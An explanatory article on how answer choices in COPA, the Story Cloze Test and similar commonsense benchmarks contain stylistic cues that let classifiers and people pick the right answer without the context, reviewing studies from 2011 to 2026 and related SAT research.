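# Finding the right answer without the story: shortcuts in the answer choices of COPA, the Story Cloze Test and similar commonsense tests

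## How the Story Cloze Test and COPA work, and what they were meant to measure

The Story Cloze Test and the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) are multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning for computer programs. Each item consists of a short context and two choices. In the Story Cloze Test, the context is a four-sentence story and the choices are two possible fifth sentences, called endings. In COPA, the context is a single sentence, called the premise, and the choices are two possible causes or two possible effects of it, called alternatives. Researchers in natural language processing published COPA in 2011 and the Story Cloze Test in 2016 to measure how well programs grasp the ordinary links between everyday events. Later work showed that a program can pick the right choice more often than chance without seeing the context, which puts in doubt what a score on these tests measures.

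One item from the Story Cloze Test shows how that can happen. These are its two endings, without the story:

- Karen became good friends with her roommate.
- Karen hated her roommate.

Both endings are ordinary sentences, and either could be true. A reader who had to guess without the story might still lean towards the first, feeling that short stories about roommates usually end well. In the story, Karen gets a roommate in her first year of college, and the roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen gladly agrees, and the show is thrilling. The first ending is now clearly right, because people who enjoy an evening out together tend to become friends. A reader who guessed and a reader who inferred the ending from the story would give the same answer and get the same score.

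### From ROCStories to the Story Cloze Test

Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, designed the Story Cloze Test to replace the Narrative Cloze Test, which had become too easy to do well on with shallow methods. In the older test, a program sees a chain of events with one missing and ranks its guesses for the gap. Ranking events simply by how common they are, so that "X said" always comes first, worked extremely well. A choice between two whole sentences seemed harder to get right with such shortcuts. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it safe to claim that any model that did well on the new test would be showing "some level of deeper story understanding".

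The Story Cloze Test draws on ROCStories, a corpus of five-sentence stories about daily life. Some 932 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the stories for an average of 26 cents each. The first release contained 49,255 stories. Workers chose their own subjects, but each story had to be realistic, have a clear beginning and end with something happening in between, and include nothing irrelevant. No sentence could exceed 70 characters. To check whether the sentences depended on one another, the team shuffled 50 random stories and asked five workers to put each one back in order. About 82% of the reconstructions matched the original exactly, so the stories do have the causal and temporal structure the team wanted.

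For the Story Cloze Test, the team drew 13,500 stories, cut off the fifth sentence and showed the other four to workers who had not written them. Each worker wrote two new endings for a story, one right and one wrong. Each ending had to include at least one of the story's characters and be realistic and sensible when read by itself. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) observes that having the same person write both endings stops a program from succeeding by telling one author's habits from another's.

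To filter the items, the team then joined each ending to its four sentences, which made 27,000 complete stories, and three workers rated each story −1, 0 or 1 for whether it was coherent. The team kept an item only if all three workers rated the story with the right ending 1 and the story with the wrong ending 0. That left 3,742 items, a little over a quarter of those collected, which the team divided at random into a validation set and a test set of 1,871 each. These two sets make up the original version of the test, SCT-v1.0.

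Schwartz and colleagues noted that nobody rated the endings without their stories. The raters therefore didn't check whether the writers had followed the rule that each ending should make sense by itself, and the filter could not catch overall differences in wording or tone between right and wrong endings.

Programs were free to learn from ROCStories, which grew to 98,159 stories by 2017, but every story there has only its author's original ending, with no wrong ending to compare it to. A program can learn from the corpus what tends to follow what in a story, but not how the test's wrong endings differ from its right ones. Only the validation set has pairs with the right answer marked. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had set it aside for tuning, but Schwartz and colleagues trained on it, and its 1,871 pairs were enough for a simple classifier to reach 72% on the test set from the endings alone.

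### The first scores

Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried nine methods on the new test, along with the trivial policy of always choosing the first ending.

| Method | How it picks an ending | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Constant choice | Always takes the first ending | 51.3% |
| Frequency | Takes the ending whose main event gets more search-engine hits | 52.0% |
| Word overlap | Takes the ending that shares more words and phrases with the story | 49.4% |
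| Word vectors | Takes the ending whose words are closer in meaning, on average, to the story's | 53.9% |
| Sentiment, whole story | Matches the story's average emotional tone | 49.2% |
| Sentiment, last sentence | Matches the tone of the fourth sentence | 52.2% |
| Skip-thoughts | Compares sentence representations learned from novels | 55.2% |
| Narrative chains, news | Uses event pairs that co-occur in news text | 47.8% |
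| Narrative chains, stories | Uses event pairs that co-occur in ROCStories | 49.4% |
| Deep Structured Semantic Model | Compares learned representations of story and ending | 58.5% |
| Human | | 100% |

With 1,871 items, random guessing scores between about 47.7% and 52.3% in 95% of trials, so most of these methods are indistinguishable from guessing. The best of them, the Deep Structured Semantic Model, uses two neural networks. One turns the four sentences of context into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a candidate ending. Training on ROCStories moves the vectors of a story and its true ending closer together. At test time, the program picks the ending whose vector is closer in direction to the story's.

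Mostafazadeh and colleagues attributed the human score of 100% to the double checking of the items, which had removed every borderline case. Because this filtering built in the perfect score, it should not be read as the result of a fresh group of people taking the test without error. Still, the gap of more than 40 points between people and programs made the test seem difficult because it required commonsense reasoning. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017) cited that gap in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* when they opened the test to competition. Eight teams entered, and the winner reached 75.2%.

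Of the original methods, Frequency is the one relevant to shortcuts, because it uses only the endings and ignores the story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues included it because items should ideally not be answerable without the context. They had in mind pairs such as "He was mad after he won" and "He was cheerful after he won", where one event is rarer in the world. The method scored 50.6% on the validation set and 52.0% on the test set, no better than guessing. This is decent evidence that improbable events did not give away the wrong endings, but hardly evidence against any other kind of giveaway. Search-engine counts don't show how people phrase a sentence when their task is to make it wrong, and the method was not trained on labelled pairs, from which it could have learned this.

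### COPA

COPA is older and smaller than the Story Cloze Test, and its makers took more care over the wording of the choices. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon wrote its 1,000 questions to test causal reasoning about everyday events. Half the questions ask for an effect. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) gave an example in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*. The premise is "The man lost his balance on the ladder", and the alternatives are that he fell off the ladder and that he climbed up it. Both are conceivable and neither follows logically from the premise, but people can easily tell which is more plausible. The other half ask for a cause, such as whether a man fell unconscious because his assailant struck him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet.

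Goodwin, Rink and colleagues (2012) wrote in *UTDHLT* that the topics came from personal stories in weblogs and from subject headings in a Library of Congress thesaurus for pictures. The weblog posts date mainly from August and September 2008, according to *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

The writer of an item starts with two events, one of which clearly causes the other. One event becomes the premise and the other the right alternative. Roemmele and Gordon (2024) explained in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* that the wrong alternative is the hard part to write. It should be related to the premise, in subject or in time, without being a salient cause or effect of it. The stolen wallet is a good example, since it belongs to the same scene as the blow to the head. The aim was to defeat programs that only register which words tend to occur near each other.

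COPA's writers were also told to keep the alternatives as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues pointed to these rules as an explicit attempt to deal with differences in style. The Story Cloze writers had a nearly opposite constraint, since each of their endings had to include a character from the story. Short sentences without names give a writer fewer ways to reveal the right answer, but COPA's right and wrong alternatives still differ in how often they contain common words such as "a" and "the".

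Two people then answered every question. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed on 26 items, which the team replaced with new ones that both raters answered alike. The team randomly split the 1,000 questions into a development set and a test set of 500 each. Gordon and colleagues put human accuracy at 99%, while Roemmele and Gordon treat it as 100%. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, measured human accuracy again on 100 development items, and the majority answer of three crowd workers was correct on all of them.

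The early programs were exactly the kind that the wrong alternatives were there to stop. Most of them relied on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words or phrases x and y occur near each other than they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In one item, the premise is that a girl wanted to wear earrings, and the alternatives are that she got her ears pierced and that she got a tattoo. Goodwin and colleagues computed this measure for pairs of phrases from a large collection of news text. The best score linking the premise to the pierced ears was −10.9, against −12.8 for the tattoo, so their program correctly chose the ears. Across the whole test set, the method got 61.8%. The best of the early systems, which counted words in 10.4 million personal stories from weblogs, got 65.4%. Guessing on 500 items almost always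 scores below about 54.4%, so both programs did better than chance, but not by much. Gordon's official page for the test, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, supplies software for checking whether two systems differ by more than luck, and by that check the gap between 61.8% and 65.4% was not significant.

The low scores led Gordon and colleagues to doubt that large bodies of text could readily supply what COPA requires. Results from language models have since overturned that doubt. Roemmele and Gordon gave Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, four worked examples and then the test questions, and it answered 97.6% correctly. They noted that the test set is freely available online, so they could not strictly rule out that the questions were in the model's training data.

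Like the Story Cloze Test, COPA came without a training set. Gordon and colleagues wanted competitors to find causal knowledge elsewhere and use it to answer the questions. Kavumba and colleagues noted that people who train models on labelled examples use the development set instead, so a model can learn from the set's 500 questions how COPA's right and wrong alternatives differ.

### The assumption that the context is necessary

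Both tests rest on the assumption that a program without the context can do no better than chance, which is 50% with two choices. Kavumba and colleagues concluded that if a program beats chance on COPA without the premise, the questions can be solved in a way their writers did not intend.

The direct check is a choices-only test, also called an ending-only, alternatives-only or premise-oblivious test. The experimenter removes the context, shows a program or a person the two choices, and counts the right answers. Accuracy above chance means the choices contain cues. A cue is any feature of a choice, such as a word, tone or length, that correlates with being right or wrong regardless of the context. A program takes a shortcut when it relies on cues instead of the link between context and choice.

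It may seem that shuffling the order of the choices already guarantees 50%. It does so only for a program that ignores what the choices say. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two choices and $y$ the position of the right one. The best accuracy that any choices-only method could reach, over items written in the same way, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(P(y=1\mid a_1,a_2),\;P(y=2\mid a_1,a_2)\big)\right].$$

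Shuffling makes $P(y=1)$ equal to one half. For the whole expression to equal one half, the probability must stay at one half after someone reads the two sentences, for practically every pair. This requirement is much stronger, and it is also stronger than the instruction the Story Cloze writers received, which was to make both endings sensible. "Karen hated her roommate" is sensible, but sentences like it could still be wrong two times out of three.

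A score reliably above chance on a choices-only test shows that the choices contain cues to the right answer, and the best score so far is a lower limit on how much they reveal. A score at chance, as with the search-engine counts of 2016, shows only that the particular method did not pick up any usable cues.

The cues a model can use depend a good deal on whether it has been trained on the test. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on labelled items from the test, so it can learn the habits of that test's writers. A zero-shot model is a language model used without any labelled items. It can't have learned those habits unless the test was in its training text, but its general training lets it estimate which sentences are likely. Given only Karen's two endings, a fine-tuned model might choose the friendship because "hated" appeared mostly in wrong answers in the validation set, while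 a zero-shot model might choose it because it assigns that sentence a higher probability.

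## How writing a wrong ending changes the way people write

Each worker who wrote endings for the Story Cloze Test wrote both a sensible ending to someone else's story and a sentence that made sense by itself but did not fit the story. Schwartz and colleagues found that people write differently in these two tasks, and that a simple program can use the difference to pick the right ending without the story.

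### Three kinds of ending

ROCStories let them compare a third job, writing a whole story including its last sentence. One of their examples has all three kinds of ending. John likes a girl at work and tries to get her attention by acting silly. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him more. The story then ends in one of these ways:

- Original: She feels flattered and asks John on a date.
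- Right: The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance.
- Wrong: John was happy about being rejected.

Schwartz and colleagues compared original endings from ROCStories with right and wrong endings from the validation set. Original endings averaged 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. People therefore wrote considerably longer endings for their own stories than for someone else's, but being asked for a right or wrong ending barely changed the length.

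Other differences are more useful for telling right endings from wrong ones. Original and right endings contain more pronouns than wrong ones. The word "and" is most common in original endings, less common in right ones and rarest in wrong ones. Exclamation marks are more common in original and right endings, while negative words such as "hates" are more common in wrong ones. These are only tendencies, and many wrong endings are long, cheerful and contain many pronouns.

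### A classifier for single endings

To find out how much these tendencies reveal together, Schwartz and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It turns an ending into a list of numbers $x$, called features, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{right}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot x)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The classifier labels the ending right if the probability is above one half, and wrong otherwise. The calculation does not use any of the story's four sentences.

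The features were of three types:

- the number of words in the ending;
- every sequence of one to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech;
- every run of four characters, counting spaces and punctuation.

Replacing content words with their parts of speech turns "Karen hated her roommate" into a name, a past-tense verb, "her" and a common noun. Schwartz and colleagues did this to capture style, which they define as whatever in the writing does not depend on content. The four-character sequences let some content back in, since "hate" is four characters long. But the word sequences alone distinguished right from wrong endings with 61.2% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the character sequences alone and 64.5% for all the features together, so most of the signal remains without the content words.

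The team ran three experiments, each with equal numbers of two kinds of ending, so that guessing would score 50%. To tell right endings from wrong ones, they trained a classifier on the validation set, holding back a tenth of it for tuning, and it scored 64.5% on the 3,742 endings of the test set. Telling original endings from right ones was easier, at 68.5%, and telling original endings from wrong ones was easiest, at 75.6%.

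A classifier can tell original endings from right ones with 68.5% accuracy, even though both are good endings. That is better than it does at telling right endings from wrong ones, which suggests that the writer's task affects the writing whether or not the result is coherent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because different people wrote the original and right endings, whereas the same person wrote both endings in each right and wrong pair.

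Schwartz and colleagues also listed the features with the largest weights for telling right endings from wrong ones. They left out any feature found in fewer than 5% of endings, since a classifier of this type can give a large weight to a rare feature.

| Feature | Points to | Weight | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word ends in "ed" | right | 0.17 | 6.5% |
| The letters "and" before a space | right | 0.15 | 13.6% |
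| An adjective | right | 0.14 | 45.8% |
| "to" followed by a verb | right | 0.13 | 20.1% |
| A "d" at the end of a word, then a word in "th" | right | 0.12 | 10.9% |
| Opens with a name | wrong | 0.21 | 54.8% |
| Last word is a common noun | wrong | 0.17 | 47.5% |
| Last two words are common nouns | wrong | 0.15 | 5.1% |
| A verb form in "-ing" | wrong | 0.11 | 10.1% |
| Opens with a name and a past-tense verb | wrong | 0.11 | 41.9% |

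Each of these features is only weak evidence. Even the largest weight, 0.21 for opening with a name, would raise the chance that an ending is wrong from 50% to about 55%. The features can also conflict within a single sentence. The wrong ending about John opens with a name and contains "being", which are signs of a wrong ending, but it also has an adjective and ends in "ed", which are signs of a right one.

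Opening with a name and ending with a common noun also helped to tell right endings from original ones. Both features are least common in original endings, more common in right endings and most common in wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why original and wrong endings were the easiest to separate. The strongest signs of an original ending were its length (weight 0.81) and an exclamation mark (0.46).

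### From judging one ending to choosing between two

Schwartz and colleagues' classifier was 64.5% accurate on single endings and, with the same weights, 72.4% accurate on the Story Cloze Test itself. On the test, they could use the fact that exactly one of the two endings is right. If the classifier gave the two endings different labels, they kept both labels. If it gave both the same label, they reversed the label with the lower probability.

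Karen's two endings show how this helps. Both "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and "Karen hated her roommate" open with a name and a past-tense verb and end with a common noun, all of which point to a wrong ending. Suppose the classifier gives the friendship a 42% probability of being right and the hatred 25% (these numbers are invented). It labels both endings as wrong, with 58% confidence for the friendship and 75% for the hatred, so one label is mistaken. The rule reverses the less certain label, so the program correctly chooses the friendship.

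In every case the rule amounts to choosing the ending with the higher probability of being right. Here are four invented pairs, with Karen's as the second:

| Pair | Probability for the right ending | Probability for the wrong ending | Correct labels | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2 of 2 | correct |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 | correct |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 of 2 | correct |
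| 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 of 2 | incorrect |

The classifier labels five of the eight endings correctly, or 62.5%, but chooses correctly in three pairs out of four. It scores both of Karen's endings too low and both endings in the third pair too high, but this doesn't affect its choices because only the order of the scores counts. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) also observed in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* that a program choosing between two endings only needs to find the one that is less wrong.

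A short calculation shows that a jump of about this size is to be expected. Suppose the classifier's scores for right and wrong endings follow bell curves of the same width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between the centres labels a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of endings correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 64.5% gives $d\approx0.74$. If the two scores in a pair are independent, the right ending has the higher score in a share $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ of pairs, which is about 70%. The remaining two points or so could arise because the paired endings share an author and a story, and anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out when the program compares them.

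### The same result from a neural network

Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, reached almost the same figure independently and with quite different tools. They set ROCStories aside and trained only on the 1,871 validation pairs. Their model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence word by word, here in both directions, and produces a vector for the whole. A further network turns the vector into a score. Training pushed the score of the right ending at least one point above that of the wrong ending, by reducing

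$$L=\max\big(0,\;1-\text{score}(\text{right})+\text{score}(\text{wrong})\big).$$

The best version, which used the story as well as the endings, scored 74.7% on the test set. Cai and colleagues then removed the story and trained a simpler version on the endings alone, and it scored 72.5%. The difference is about 41 items out of 1,871. (A person who tried the same task on 100 pairs got 78 right.)

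People who had the story agreed on the answer to every item, so the story contains what is needed to answer the questions, despite the small difference it made to the model's score. But that small difference gives reason to doubt that a high score means a model understood the story. Anyone who saw only the 74.7% might have taken it for progress in story comprehension, when a model without the story could do almost as well. Cai and colleagues concluded that a meaningful system for this test must at least beat the best model that uses only the endings.

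### How weak cues add up

To find out what their model might be using, Cai and colleagues tried four rules, each of which picks an ending by a single property. For sentiment they used software that rates how positive a sentence is. For negation they counted words such as "not", "never" and "rarely". For likelihood they trained a trigram language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on the endings in ROCStories.

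| Rule | Share of items where it applies | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more positive ending | 65.9% | 58.7% |
| Choose the ending with fewer negation words | 20.7% | 55.4% |
| Choose the longer ending | 100% | 53.2% |
| Choose the ending the trigram model finds likelier | 100% | 54.6% |

The accuracies cover all the items, including those where a rule does not apply, so they understate how strong some of the cues are. If a rule guesses wherever it does not apply, its overall accuracy is $\tfrac12(1-a)+ar$, where $a$ is the share of items where it applies and $r$ is its accuracy on those. Solving for $r$ gives about 63% for the sentiment rule and 76% for the negation rule, which counts negation words and applies to roughly one pair in five.

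The rules also do better together than separately. Suppose a program goes by negation where it applies, by sentiment where negation does not apply, and by length in the remaining items. If the cues are independent of one another, the program would score

$$0.207\times0.76+0.793\times(0.659\times0.63+0.341\times0.53)\approx0.63.$$

The best of its three rules scores only 58.7% by itself. The true combined figure is probably somewhat lower than 63%, because negation and sentiment overlap, since a sentence such as "She didn't want it" may count as negative on both. But the same method works with many more cues. A logistic regression adds up thousands of small weights (the full system that Schwartz and colleagues built had 7,651 features), so even a cue worth half a point helps.

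The single-property rules explain only part of what the neural network learned. The scores of Cai and colleagues' endings-only model correlated weakly with the sentiment ratings (0.214), the trigram model (0.135) and length (0.047). In their word counts, "great", "new", "found" and the exclamation mark were among the 50 most frequent words in right endings but not in wrong ones. The reverse was true of "not", "never", "did", "hated" and the "n't" of words like "didn't".

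### The comparison with lying

Schwartz and colleagues noticed that wrong endings resemble deceptive writing. Earlier research had found that lies contain fewer pronouns and more negative words than truthful text, and that length can also help identify them. Truthful text also tends to have more adjectives, as right endings do. One explanation in that research is that making something up takes mental effort, which affects the wording. Writing a sentence that has to be sensible yet wrong may put people in a similar state of mind.

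The link between the writing task and writers' mental states is a hypothesis, because the experiments measured only the sentences, not the writers' effort or mood. Schwartz and colleagues said that writing a wrong ending is not the same as deceiving someone, and that the link to mental states needed further investigation. On their conference poster, they presented it as an open question.

A less psychological explanation would account for several of the same facts. The quickest way to write a wrong ending that keeps the story's characters and setting is to deny that a character wants what they evidently want. Some published items do exactly this. Gina has searched for her phone and runs out to check the car, and in the wrong ending she no longer wants the phone. Kathy has just bought a pair of expensive shoes, and in the wrong ending she hates buying shoes. Writers who work like this will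 produce negations and words like "hated" whatever their state of mind. Sentence flow could also explain the names, since a writer can use "she" in a sentence that follows from the one before but may need to repeat "Kathy" in one that breaks with the story. No experiment in these papers separates the two explanations, and both could be true.

Either way, the instructions to writers matter. COPA's rules on brevity and names left little room for many of the features above, and the same classifier scored only 53.2% there, close to guessing. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that COPA's smaller size may partly explain the low score, because a classifier learns less from fewer examples. They also suggested collecting sentences that people wrote for other purposes and having raters judge how well each one fits, so that nobody has to write a wrong ending.

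### Why the precautions did not reveal the problem

Having the same worker write both endings of a pair controls only for differences between people. The cues that Schwartz and colleagues found come from the difference between writing a right ending and writing a wrong one, which affects most writers in the same way.

The cues may even be easier to use when the same person writes both endings. An ending's score can be treated as the sum of a part due to the author's habits, a part due to the task of writing a right or wrong ending, and chance variation. Someone who never uses exclamation marks will leave them out of both endings, so the author's part cancels out when the two are compared, while the part due to the task remains.

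*A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) reported that the Story Cloze Test had challenged every model tried, and predicted that it would be an effective measure of story understanding. But eight of the nine methods compared an ending with its story, and none learned from pairs with the right answer marked. The low scores were falsely reassuring because they showed only that those ways of using the story did not work.

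Sentiment is the clearest example. The 2016 baselines rated sentences with a tool from Stanford University and matched the ending's tone to the story's, which worked no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues used the same tool to choose the more positive ending, ignoring the story, and got 58.7%. Bugert, Puzikov and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt did the same after noticing a bias towards happy endings in 200 validation items, and scored 60.2% (workshop proceedings *LSDSem 2017*). The choice of tool also mattered. Michael Flor and Swapna Somasundaran of the Educational Testing Service matched tone using a different sentiment dictionary and were right in 60.7% of the test stories where their program detected sentiment.

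Training on more stories would not have exposed the cues that mark wrong endings, because ROCStories has no wrong endings. Cai and colleagues trained a trigram model on about 50,000 stories, and it still scored below 55%.

### What the other systems of 2017 learned

The eight teams in the 2017 competition all had to work around this lack of wrong endings. Some trained on the validation pairs, as Schwartz and colleagues did, and others created wrong endings for the stories in ROCStories. Teams that tried both scored much higher with the validation pairs, although there were only 1,871 pairs and almost 100,000 stories. Niko Schenk and Christian Chiarcos of Goethe University Frankfurt scored 63.2% with created endings and 70.0% with validation pairs, using the same word vectors but a different classifier. Bugert and colleagues took endings from similar stories and changed the names to fit. Their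 network scored 58.4% when trained on these endings and 71.7% when trained on validation pairs.

Cues are an obvious reason for the gap, since only the validation pairs contain endings that people wrote to be wrong, but there may be other reasons. Endings borrowed from other stories are often off the subject, so a model may learn to detect a change of subject, which helps little when the real wrong endings stay on the subject. Melissa Roemmele, one of COPA's makers, and three colleagues got the best result with manufactured endings, 67.2%. They mixed four kinds, including random endings from other stories and sentences repeated from earlier in the same story. Their model could not learn how people write wrong endings, so its score is better evidence that a model can connect a story to its ending than the higher scores of some competitors are.

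Several teams also compared models with and without the story. Mihaylov and Frank (2017), in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, averaged the word vectors in each text and added measures of how similar the story and ending were. Srinivasan and colleagues used sentence vectors from a network trained on novels. The table compares their results with those of the two endings-only studies above.

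| Study | Endings alone | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Mihaylov and Frank, vectors trained on news | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| Mihaylov and Frank, vectors enriched with a knowledge graph | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, whole story | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, last sentence of the story | 72.6% | 76.5% |

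The winning system scored 75.2% by combining the style features with a language model trained on ROCStories. The language model alone scored 67.7%, using each ending's probability given the story divided by its probability without the story. Adding it raised the style features' accuracy by only 2.8 points.

When Mihaylov and Frank kept only the measures of similarity between story and ending, accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, depending on the word vectors. Their models were far more accurate when they used the endings without the story. The researchers suspected a bias in how the workers had written the endings.

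Srinivasan and colleagues' model scored one point lower with the whole story than with no story, but almost four points higher with only the fourth sentence. The one-point loss means little, because they trained the whole-story version only once and averaged the others over five runs. The gain from the fourth sentence is more substantial, and they suggested two possible explanations. The possible continuations may narrow as a story nears its end, so that the earlier sentences mostly add confusion. Or the workers may have looked mainly at the fourth sentence when they wrote their endings, in which case the gain would also reflect how people made the test.

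Mostafazadeh and colleagues' overview of the competition left open whether the style classifier succeeded because of a quirk of this test or because of something general about how stories end. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), who rewrote the test, wrote of "human-authorship biases" in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*. Another result from Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that both the test's quirks and general features of endings played a part. They trained their endings-only model on ROCStories, using the true last sentences as right endings and random sentences from other stories as wrong ones, and it scored 60.8% on the test. If the random sentences came from anywhere in a story, the model could learn only what a last sentence usually looks like, and the test's right endings must look more like last sentences than its wrong endings do. This general knowledge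 accounts for about 11 points above chance. The same model reached 72.6%, almost 12 points more, when it could learn from endings that people had written to be wrong.

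## What people can tell from the endings alone

A program trained on the validation set learns from 1,871 endings that people deliberately wrote to be wrong. Most human readers have no such examples, but they know a lot about everyday life. Cai and colleagues tested how well a person could choose between endings without seeing the story. They gave 100 randomly chosen pairs from the validation set to one annotator, a native English speaker who was familiar with the task. He chose the ending he thought more likely in each pair and got 78 right.

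Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than once in 100 million attempts, so he was certainly getting information from the endings. How much is harder to pin down with only 100 pairs. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers is right, a standard 95% interval for the true accuracy (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

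A score of 78 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 69% to 85%. That range includes the 72.5% that the team's neural network scored on endings alone, so the study does not show that the man was better at this than the network. At 78%, he would have needed to judge about 250 pairs before luck became an unlikely explanation for the gap. He and the network were also tested on different items, his from the validation set and the network's from the test set.

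The interval accounts only for luck in which pairs he got. It doesn't measure how much people differ, which would take more than one annotator. His familiarity with the task may also have helped, because a reader who knows that a worker wrote one of the two endings to be wrong can look for signs of that, while a newcomer might not think to. The result is good evidence that an informed reader can beat chance by a wide margin, but a poor estimate of what an ordinary reader would score.

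Suppose he could tell the answer in a share $k$ of the pairs and guessed the rest, getting half of those right. Then $k+\tfrac12(1-k)=0.78$, so $k=0.56$. Someone who knew the answer to 56 pairs and tossed a coin for the other 44 would do as well on average. The ends of the interval give 38 and 70 pairs. The 56 is only a rough figure, because real judgements come in degrees.

Reading the story raises people's accuracy by 22 percentage points, if we use the built-in human score of 100%, but it raises the accuracy of Cai and colleagues' model by only 2.2 points.

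### What gave the endings away

The annotator noticed differences partly in tone and negation, which the team's one-property rules also picked up. But he also found endings that would be unlikely in almost any story. One pair was "the glasses fixed his headaches immediately" and "the optometrist gave him comfortable sneakers". Both endings are pleasant and neither contains a negation, but optometrists don't usually provide shoes. Another pair was "I practice all the time now" and "I hope I drop the batons", and people rarely hope to drop batons they are holding.

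A story could make the odd ending right, such as one about an optometrist who collects running shoes and gives a pair to a friend. Cai and colleagues acknowledged this but thought such stories were rare in the test. They did not count how many of the 78 right answers depended on tone, negation or this sort of oddity.

The style classifier that Schwartz and colleagues built could not have detected the problem with the sneakers. It represents the ending as "the", a noun, a verb, "him", an adjective and a noun. "The optometrist gave him new glasses" has the same pattern and would be a good ending. The sneakers ending has two of the ten strongest features that Schwartz and colleagues listed, an adjective and a final common noun, but these almost cancel out, and the glasses ending has none of the ten.

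The classifier's four-character sequences preserve fragments such as "opto" and "snea", but the classifier only adds up their separate weights. Optometrists and sneakers are unremarkable separately, and nothing in the sum represents how strange they are together. A program could learn the combination from labelled examples if enough wrong endings contained it, but a set of 1,871 pairs may not include another optometrist. People don't need labelled examples because they already know what optometrists do before they see the test.

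Cai and colleagues' trigram model can't link "optometrist" to "sneakers", which comes four words later, because it only uses three words at a time. Their neural network was better able to link them because it started from word vectors learned from Wikipedia and news text, which carry some information about which words belong together. No experiment shows how much the network used that information.

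The annotator also had the advantage that the two endings in a pair belong to the same story. For example, glasses, headaches and an optometrist are enough to suggest that a man with headaches had his eyes tested. Once a reader has guessed that much, choosing an ending is close to the original task, so it is debatable whether such guessing counts as common sense.

### No comparable figure for COPA

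Nobody appears to have published a test in which people answer COPA questions without the premise. Judging from the published items, people would probably find this harder than choosing a Story Cloze ending without the story. Falling off a ladder and climbing up one are both ordinary events, as are getting one's ears pierced and getting a tattoo. Because the wrong alternatives fit the scene, few are as absurd as the optometrist's sneakers. This is a guess from a handful of examples, and a short experiment could test it.

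Human scores from the answer choices alone are also scarce for newer commonsense tests. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in twelve multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in a described scene, and PIQA, which asks how to carry out a physical task. Language models answered without seeing the question, then guessed what it was. Human annotators checked whether the guessed question matched the real one, but did not try to answer from the choices alone.

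### Reading tests without the passage

Much more evidence about people comes from school testing, where researchers have long known that pupils can answer some reading-comprehension questions without reading the passage. Pupils in these experiments still see the question, which makes the task easier than a choices-only test, but they usually have four or five choices to pick from, which makes it harder.

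In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students on the reading section of the SAT, the American college-entrance test. Without the passages, the students scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the section depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

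Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, studied how students answer reading questions correctly without seeing the passages. They gave questions like those planned for the revised SAT to verbally able students at eight secondary schools, then asked about their methods. The students most often said that they chose answers consistent with the other questions about the same passage, or that they used the whole set of questions and answers to work out the passage's main theme. These two methods also led to right answers more often than the others did.

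Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reported that Powers and Wilson compared 350 high-school juniors, who answered without the passages, with 10,000 students who had taken the new test with them. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students with passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The gap may understate how much the passages help, because they had picked verbally able juniors. Half of the juniors thought skipping the passage might be worthwhile if time was short, but most still recommended reading it.

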